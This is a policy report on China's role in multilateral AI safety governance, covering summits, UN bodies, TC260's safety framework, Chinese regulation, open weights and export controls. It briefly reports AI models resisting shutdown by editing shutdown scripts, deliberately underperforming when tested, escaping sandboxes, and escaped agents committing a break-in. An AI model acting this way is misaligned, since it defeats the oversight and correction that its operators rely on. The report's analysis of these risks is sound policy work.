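# China's participation in international AI safety coordination and its effect on multilateral governance

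## The bodies that discuss AI safety and the ways a state can take part

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese official who talks about AI safety may be referring to what an English speaker would call national security. Governments now discuss these harms at dedicated summits, at the United Nations, in regional groups and in bilateral talks. China joins most of the meetings open to it and has begun to set up its own bodies. The United States, home of the leading developers, attends some meetings, sends junior staff to others and has refused to sign texts that most of its allies accepted.

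### Risks that cross borders

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people in other countries can download its trained parameters and run it without any border check. Yaqi Li argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that a system with faulty aims built in San Francisco endangers users in Shanghai, and vice versa, and that this shared risk grows as the two countries' AI capabilities converge. Misuse can also cause harm across borders. Someone can use AI to help attack a power grid on another continent, and a pathogen designed with a model's help can spread between countries as people travel.

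Washington accepts much of this list. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's policy program, warns that the most capable models may bring new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for allies to adopt American methods of screening orders for synthetic DNA. Experts agree even more closely. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a closed discussion whose participants compared the two main international assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the first report of a new UN scientific panel. Both assessments cover biological risks, cyberattacks, deepfake harassment and disruption of labor markets, and both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before releasing a system.

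Governments attend these meetings partly because they fear harm from AI, but many also want access to the technology. Organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's 2026 meeting on AI. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, meaning help with training, computing and models for countries that lack them. Most other groups put safety first. Nearly every agenda therefore covers both safety and development, and a power that can offer models and training can expect others to listen to it on both.

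### Kinds of forum

A universal forum is open to all 193 UN members. The newest is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, calls it the first AI governance platform with a General Assembly mandate that brings together states and everyone else concerned. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. Open membership gives such a meeting legitimacy but leaves it with less substance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* called the resolution that created the Dialogue a "minimum common denominator", and the resolution's drafters excluded military uses of AI.

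Plurilateral forums limit membership to a chosen group. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies, while the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies around the Pacific, including China and the United States. A small group of like-minded states can act faster, but states outside it then face rules that others wrote. China often makes this objection, and at the UN in 2025 it warned against AI governance as "a game of the club of wealthy nations". American officials worry instead about giving rivals a say, and America's AI Action Plan calls for plurilateral controls on AI technology to avoid depending on treaty bodies that include those rivals.

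The most important bilateral talks here are between China and the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel estimated the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An understanding between the two would therefore cover most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

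Diplomats call talks between governments "Track 1" and talks between experts who do not speak for governments "Track 2." The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue since 2019, and China Focus credits it with a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Experts can meet even when their governments refuse to talk, but they cannot make commitments on their behalf, and Li concedes that their work rarely reaches policymakers. The UN's scientific panel has features of both tracks, since the General Assembly appoints its 40 members, who then work as independent experts. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicize the evidence.

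The main bodies, as they stood in late 2026, are these:

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Compares national experience and policies; meets next in New York in May 2027 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Reports each year on the evidence about AI |
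| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN members | Develops technical standards and runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva |
| AI summits, from Bletchley Park (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Governments, companies and experts whom the host invites | Usually end in a political declaration |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, without China | Issues leaders' declarations, in 2026 on children's online safety among other subjects |
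| APEC | 21 Pacific economies, including China and the United States | Agrees voluntary cooperation by consensus |
| World AI Conference (WAIC) | Guests of the Chinese government in Shanghai | Combines a yearly trade and research fair with a government-level meeting on AI governance |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 states signed the founding agreement in July 2026 | China-initiated body for AI cooperation, with its headquarters in Shanghai |
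| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, 24 signatories by mid-2026 | Works to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Public bodies that test frontier models | Compares methods of measuring and evaluating AI systems |

### Declarations, treaties and standards

Most of these meetings produce, at best, a declaration that states endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes a typical case. In February 2026, 86 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organizations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. A government that ignores such a declaration may suffer some embarrassment. Diplomats argue over the wording mainly because negotiators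 at the next meeting tend to start from text that states have already accepted.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A state that has only signed has not yet taken on the treaty's main duties. Very few treaties cover AI, but the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more member states than the European Union, opened one for signature in 2024. An agreement that founds an intergovernmental organization is normally a treaty as well, so the number of states that sign it is a poor guide to how many will become members.

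A General Assembly resolution cannot require a state to regulate its developers in a particular way, but it can create a body and give it a task. The Assembly created the Dialogue and the panel this way in August 2025.

Committees of engineers and officials write technical standards, which specify, for example, how to test a model or classify an incident. Compliance is voluntary until a law or contract refers to the standard, and then the standard can matter more than any declaration. In 2026, European committees approved the first of a series of standards to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Because standards can carry this weight, there is rivalry over committee seats. The White House complained in its Action Plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition, though CSIS judges that China's heavy investment in standards work has had mixed results.

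IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that remarks by individual leaders at APEC do not amount to an agreement among the members. A good deal of reporting on AI diplomacy, on the Chinese side as much as the American, rests on leaders' speeches.

### Grades of participation

A state has the most influence over a body it founds, because founders write the charter and often secure the headquarters. Hosting a meeting gives the next most influence, since the host can influence the agenda, the guest list and the first draft of any text to be signed. Signing gives less, because a signatory may have had no part in writing the text. The rank of a state's representatives also matters. A minister can settle a disputed phrase on the spot, whereas working-level staff, who have no political authority of their own, mostly read out a prepared position and report home.

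Recent US behavior illustrates most of the weaker grades of participation. The United States sent working-level staff to the UN Dialogue in Geneva, where an adviser from the White House science office spoke for it. It attended the Paris summit in February 2025 but did not sign the declaration, and it did not attend the ceremony that launched the UN Dialogue in September 2025. The remaining grade, exclusion, more often applies to China. When France hosted the G7 in June 2026, it brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, but not China.

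These grades cannot be ranked on a single scale, because a state may send a senior delegation to a summit and still decline to sign. Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris, but the United States signed nothing there. A year later it sent a less senior delegation to New Delhi and endorsed the declaration. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led that delegation, with two under secretaries and an ambassador, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

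### American policy since January 2025

Until 2025, American administrations of both parties helped write international texts on AI. According to CSIS, during Donald Trump's first presidency the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI; under Joe Biden it joined the Bletchley Declaration and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI.

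The change began on January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of returning to office. The refusal in Paris followed three weeks later. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and by December the international network of such institutes had dropped the word too. American officials in Paris had not rejected global governance outright, but Kratsios did so at the UN Security Council in September 2025. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) repeated the rejection as the president's policy, called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and offered to work with individual countries instead.

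Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest defense of the policy in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance must be local because it has to serve particular people, that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety could itself become an instrument of tyranny. He offered American technology for other countries to own and run within their own borders. The administration is also open about a competitive motive. If the world builds on American chips and models, American practice becomes the standard without a negotiation. Critics reply that the United States loses influence by not taking part. Axios (2025) warned that after an AI disaster the country might be outside any agreement on how to respond. CSIS expected the refusal to weaken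 the UN Dialogue in the near term and to leave an opening for China.

American policy is less clearly a withdrawal than the speeches suggest. In the Action Plan, the White House told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in international bodies to argue for lighter rules and against authoritarian influence. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, read this as a call for a more assertive posture in those bodies, while CSIS took Kratsios's Security Council speech as a sign that the administration wanted to shrink their role. What the United States did later fits neither reading well. It let the General Assembly create the scientific panel by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration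 that month. It also founded Pax Silica and, at a summit of the group it hosted in June 2026, signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries.

The US administration has not ruled out cooperation on narrower dangers. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, spoke of possible coordination on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that he also said the administration had not decided how to proceed. At APEC, the United States kept the same message on AI even as its attendance changed from one year to the next. It skipped the leaders' part of the 2025 meeting, but Trump attended the next one in the Chinese city of Shenzhen in November 2026. He granted that AI has "some bad elements" and told the other leaders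 that the United States would oppose robust regulation of it.

Chinese and American participation varies by forum, so the common view that China is present and the United States absent has to be checked for each one. China has no seat in the G7 or Pax Silica. Both countries attended in Geneva, where Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN office there, spoke about AI divides. They differed in the rank of their speakers and in what they wanted the Dialogue to become.

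## What China proposes abroad and requires of its own developers

Jia Guide spoke in Geneva about the divide between countries that have advanced AI and countries that lack it. Chinese officials have raised this divide in their main proposals since 2023, usually along with a demand that AI stay under human control. Regulators in Beijing also write about human control in a document they revise every September, but most of their requirements for Chinese developers concern other things.

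### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. In this short list of principles, China asserted that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It objected to exclusive groups and to the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, a complaint aimed mainly at American limits on chip sales. It also asked developers to keep AI under human control, encouraged them to share technology on open-source terms, and backed talks within the UN about a new international institution for AI.

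Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own action plan. Its thirteen points are closer to a work program, covering computing infrastructure for developing countries, shared data, energy use, technical standards, safety testing and emergency response. China also promised to support the UN's planned scientific panel and Dialogue. At the same event, Li proposed the organization that became WAICO.

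A government white paper on global governance in general followed in June 2026. A month later Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time. He asked how people can get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to ethical problems, and how AI can reach everyone while the divide widens. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) reported that his concrete offers were mostly to developing countries. China will provide 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, set up AI application centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system called MAZU. The training offer is modest. Divided evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the developing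 countries' caucus at the UN, it comes to seven or eight places a year for each.

Xi also spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, commenting in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of the risk as specific to AI. He had used similar language about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January, but outsiders see only summaries of such sessions. The Shanghai speech was public, with foreign leaders on the program. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi also gave safety more prominence than Chinese leaders had in earlier speeches, where it came near the end in a list with other governance topics. Xi emphasized "inherent and secondary" risks, roughly those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its spread through society, and asked for an early warning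 system.

### What the proposals have in common

Since 2023 Chinese officials have wanted the UN to be the main place where states make rules for AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening in Shanghai. But China has also founded its own organization outside the UN, WAICO, and official texts have begun to include it. In 2025, China's main document on AI risk called for advancing global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. In the 2026 version, the principle on international cooperation names only WAICO.

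In these texts, sovereignty means that each government chooses its own rules and foreign suppliers obey them. Xi extended the idea to culture in Shanghai, saying that AI should not erode the uniqueness of other nations. The American position is closer to this than either government admits, since Kratsios also wants governance to be local. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that Beijing would apply its principle evenly. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, which is partly meant to reduce its dependence on Chinese models.

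Equal access depends on capacity-building, because a country without computers or trained staff gains little from a right to use AI. China's demand for access is also directed at American export controls. Xi asked states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, China's standard description of those controls.

China can also support this argument by presenting its companies' open-weight releases as a public good. Li's report puts downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, it led a widely watched ranking for one kind of coding. The day after the release, Xi told the conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) recounts.

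Human control is the hardest demand to define. Arcesati points out that "controllability" (*kekong*) has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's leading theory journal the day before Xi's speech suggests a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgment and human power. Western safety debates focus mostly on the narrower danger that a very capable system escapes its operators.

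### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials come closest to that narrower meaning in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The national computer emergency response center organized work on the second version. For the third, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology center, research institutes and companies, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

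| Version | Published | On loss of control | Other additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Sorts risks into those of the technology and those of its use |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | Secondary risks such as lost jobs; more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life |
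| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI that improves itself might outrun human foresight; models already evade controls in tests | Risks of AI agents and robots; a framework for managing the risks of agents |

The concern about loss of control predates version 3.0, although Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, presents it as an addition of that version. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, traces it to the first version, which did not rule out that AI might one day compete with humans for control. A commentary that the CAC later published on version 2.0 tied the new principle to threats to human survival.

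TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats the danger as only a future one. It describes models that refused to stop after a shutdown command and edited or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue a task. It also describes models that recognized a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems. The framework lists these behaviors, along with hallucination, among the flaws of today's models, and warns that they may defeat both human intervention and the tests meant to detect them. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control.

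The drafters clearly drew on Xi's speech. They set out to answer four "questions of the era", evidently the four he had asked in Shanghai, and their guiding principle repeats his phrase about risk awareness and secure, controllable AI. They also propose research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks. But they call promoting innovation the first priority, and preventing risk the starting point and goal of the work. They recommend regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies may try new products and make mistakes under supervision.

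The framework is not legally binding because it is a technical document from a standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, and describes the annual update as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without issuing new hard law. This approach is practical because a committee, unlike a legislature, can revise guidance every year. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework still matters because regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. That possibility gives Chinese companies a reason to take it seriously.

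Version 2.0 sometimes identifies a risk without proposing much to address it. It warns that open-source models would help criminals train malicious ones, but its countermeasure is a single sentence saying that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that response unsatisfying, though it considered the admission of the risk significant in itself.

### What the law requires

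China's binding rules for AI companies mainly cover content and data. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for SCSP, an American think tank on technological competition, Lee (2026) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces content rules, receives algorithm filings, conducts security assessments and oversees the labeling of synthetic media. Lee argues that a Chinese developer can lose its business now over an answer on a politically sensitive subject, while a future capability threshold is a remote worry.

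Measures aimed at frontier risks are weaker. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it gives developers no new obligations, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, cover current harms but not frontier risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led benchmark for testing models, in development by July 2026, addresses data leaks and hallucinations.

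The rules for agents come closest to the subject of Xi's warning. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines telling developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behavior. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and leave the final decision with the user. TC260 had done some of the preparatory work in a 90-page report on agents. The report covers eleven threats, mostly near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* cites the report's measures for limiting agents' autonomy as a sign of some concern about human control.

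A general AI law may change this. In mid-2025, China's legislative plans suggested no urgency about passing one. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader legislation. Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

### What developers promised and what they publish

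Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating when they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that threshold. In December 2024, an initial group of seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a voluntary domestic pledge that the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinates. They promised to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them before release.

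The best available evidence on compliance comes from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm that reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and that nine of those models had the result available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

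These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have run tests they didn't publish. DeepSeek reportedly evaluates frontier risks internally without releasing the results. The count also begins three years before either pledge, so it is a harsh test of whether firms kept their word. Still, nine results published at or before launch in almost six years is very few, and outsiders cannot check tests that a company keeps private.

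Several Chinese companies changed their practice in the autumn of 2026, according to Thorbecke. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include evaluations of frontier risks by an independent third party. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing the model's weights in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

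Tencent's step is the most informative, because outsiders did some of the testing and the results are public. Moonshot gave up some performance. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, because keeping its best model closed also lets the company charge more for it.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Third-party testing is also growing in China. In November 2025 Concordia AI opened its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, testers benchmark a model's capabilities and its safeguards, then combine the results in a risk index. A capable model with strong safeguards can therefore receive a lower risk score than a less capable model with poor ones.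 Concordia AI says in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that it started the project because developers' self-assessments follow no common standard and lack independent verification, and because one-off third-party tests do not show change over time.

The results have become less reassuring. For the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was not. It launched a second version of the platform at WAIC on July 19, and in August its *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from the new version of the platform, so its direction is more reliable than its size. Since the platform covers American and Chinese developers together, the increase does not by itself show that Chinese models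 are more dangerous than others.

Other Chinese testers found similar weaknesses. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and concluded that the basic components of a loss of control are already present and measurable. A state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In a long report on AI safety, the think tank also accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered an escape unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A more concrete sign of the risk came in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

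### Open weights

China's support for open models is in tension with its warnings about loss of control, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. TC260's version 3.0 says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair all its copies at once. It also criticizes closed models because the company alone designs the safeguards, keeps the rules opaque, and leaves outsiders little means of auditing them.

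Chinese developers defend open models partly on security grounds, because security teams can inspect and adapt them. A July 2026 incident supports their argument. Hugging Face, a model repository, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyze a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

The commercial and political gains are larger. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill toward China, customers for Chinese cloud services, and attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff. Open releases also help companies that are short of chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next model, because users can supply their own computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a once-in-a-generation chance for Beijing to make other countries depend on Chinese technology,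 as long as the United States offers no cheap open alternative. She still expects the policy to become harder to sustain. Frontier models cost more to train each year, which tempts companies to close them and charge for access, and open releases become more dangerous as models become more powerful.

Officials were already weighing restrictions when Xi praised open source. Nine days before his speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible bar on public release (CNAS 2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes one possible outcome, "tiered governance", in which Beijing would sort models by risk. CNAS, an American security policy think tank, points out that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure dangerous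 capabilities, so officials will sometimes misclassify models, and a model approved by mistake is then available to anyone in the world.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the country's catalog of controlled technology exports. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need permission. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

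The controls would apply when a company deploys a model with restricted technology abroad, but not to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is how most foreign customers use commercial models. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers overseas. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would likely let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of what leaves the country. A new open-weight model is not yet public when its developer decides to release it, so under this wording one that contains restricted technology would presumably need the simplified license. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad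 of Concordia AI concluded that the draft would not end open-weight releases.

Consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of publication. The ministry cited misuse as one reason, giving the example of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure. Chinese analysts consulted by Global Times put more emphasis on keeping core technology in China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

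The proposed controls are hard to reconcile with what China asks of other countries. A month before the draft, TC260 listed as a risk to AI safety that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. China's proposed controls are so far narrower than American chip controls. But Beijing now accepts that a government may withhold AI technology for national security, and it disagrees with Washington over how far that power should extend.

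### Competing readings of China's motives

Lu of Eurasia Group offers the reading most favorable to Beijing. In this account, officials thought regulating applications was enough while Chinese models lagged, because the safety of the underlying models seemed a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, the problem is China's too, and a country that wants to lead has to engage with others' concerns. The sequence of official texts mostly supports this account, but TC260 wrote about loss of control in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind, and Xi first raised it in relation to AI only in 2026. Concern seems to have started among specialists and later reached the leadership. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives a similar account, in which groups inside China raised the issue, the leaders took some interest, and they brought it up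 for discussion without deciding what they think.

Documents and decisions that bring China little credit abroad also suggest that its concern about AI risks is not only diplomatic. TC260 did not need to describe models that resist shutdown to win diplomatic support in Africa, and Moonshot did not weaken its own product for diplomatic effect. Beijing's reaction when Americans raise the same risks is evidence against this view. On September 14, 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" in response to an essay he had written (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). TC260 released version 3.0, with its warning about AI that improves itself, on the same day. The accusation and the warning are consistent if the ministry was objecting to who sets the terms, since Amodei had framed AI as a race between democracies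 and authoritarian states, but they are harder to reconcile if China's leadership shares his sense of urgency.

Schaefer puts more weight on markets and standing. She reads Xi's offer to developing countries as a way of steering them toward Chinese technology, and WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over governance. The timing of Kimi K3 supports her reading, as does an export draft that would not restrict paid access to Chinese models. Some American analysts go further. One told Axios for *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used earlier talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to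 make and keep firm commitments on AI safety. The July discussions about closing off the best models do not fit a purely commercial motive, because Chinese companies would lose foreign users. The aim could be to protect know-how, as Arcesati suggests.

Lee argues that China's main aim is political control. In Lee's account, American debates weigh speed against safety, while the Chinese debate weighs it against the party's control over information, data and social order. Lee therefore questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026 in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen named six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. His examples were hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and a convincing forgery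 of a senior leader setting off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter data governance and better monitoring, but not slower development. Lee acknowledges that China has a community of frontier-risk researchers, including those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who have drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but finds that it has far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

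Chinese rules are good evidence for Lee's argument. They impose binding duties on content, labeling and registration, where the party's own interests are at stake, but address the danger of a model escaping its operators only through frameworks, guidelines and pledges. Thorbecke draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same instinct, arguing that a government obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate machines that act on their own, whatever its spokesmen say about American fearmongering. That argument works for loss of control and for cyberattacks on China, but it is weaker on transparency, because a state can require its companies to report test results to a ministry without letting anyone abroad see them.

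These motives can coexist, and different ministries probably weigh them differently. The planned AI law should show which matters most in domestic policy. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. If the law requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities and withhold models that have them, Beijing will have made a real sacrifice for frontier safety. Lee's account will be hard to dispute if the binding articles cover only content, data and labels.

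## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Two weeks after Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese vice minister attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China signed the main declaration at every summit except Seoul, and the United States signed at every one except Paris. The summits' focus gradually shifted from potential catastrophic harm from frontier AI to investment in the technology and access to it.

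### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted governments to agree on the dangers of frontier AI and wanted Britain to lead in governing it. His decision to invite China to the summit angered members of his own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to reconsider and to work with allies instead. In her letter, quoted in LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, she wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said engaging with China only made Britain look weak.

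Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued in HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field.

Truss's objection would have been stronger against a treaty. The governments at Bletchley promised to identify risks of shared concern, develop their own risk-based policies and keep meeting, and they accepted that national approaches would differ, so China had little to violate. Her argument applies better to joint work on testing models, where a partner might learn something of military or commercial value, and Britain excluded China from that part of the summit. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank,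 thought afterwards that Sunak had survived the controversy.

The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. He called for a risk-based testing system and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that his delegation also asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance. Wu also wanted AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms.

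Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also recognized risks from "unintended issues of control", which is close to what Chinese officials now call loss of control. Much of the text is less alarming, including its support for innovation and for helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

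By signing the Bletchley Declaration, China endorsed the same description of AI's dangers as the United States, but it took on no obligation to test its models. It signed ten months before TC260 published the first version of its safety framework, so Chinese diplomats had accepted the idea of catastrophic harm before regulators at home wrote much about it. China's signature, like those of India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, also made the declaration harder to dismiss as a Western project.

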